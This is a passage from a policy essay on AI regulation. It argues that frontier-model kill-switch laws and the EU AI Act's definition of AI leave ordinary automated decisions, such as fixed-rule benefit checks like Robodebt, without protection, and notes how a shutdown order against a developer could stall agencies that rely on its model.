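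| Chatbot with hundreds of millions of users | Only as part of a high-risk system | Yes, if it meets the cost and revenue thresholds |

The AI Act leaves a gap for fixed-rule systems because its definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. South Africa's grant checks would probably fall outside the definition for the same reason. Claimants harmed by such a system would have to rely for protection on administrative law and the courts, which were also used to challenge both Robodebt and the South African checks.

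A law about catastrophic risk can reasonably ignore small models, and the federal government doesn't need an emergency power to halt a hiring tool. But legislators shouldn't assume that a kill switch for frontier models also protects people from ordinary automated decisions. People affected by those decisions need an operator who can stop the system, a regulator who can force the operator to stop it, and a way to get wrong decisions reversed.

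The proposals could still affect everyday systems indirectly. If the benefits agency processed applications with a rented frontier model, a shutdown order against the developer would stop the agency's work too. The bill would require the developer to notify users only "as soon as practicable" after the order, so the agency might first learn of it when the model stopped responding. Its backlog would grow even if it had used the model without fault.
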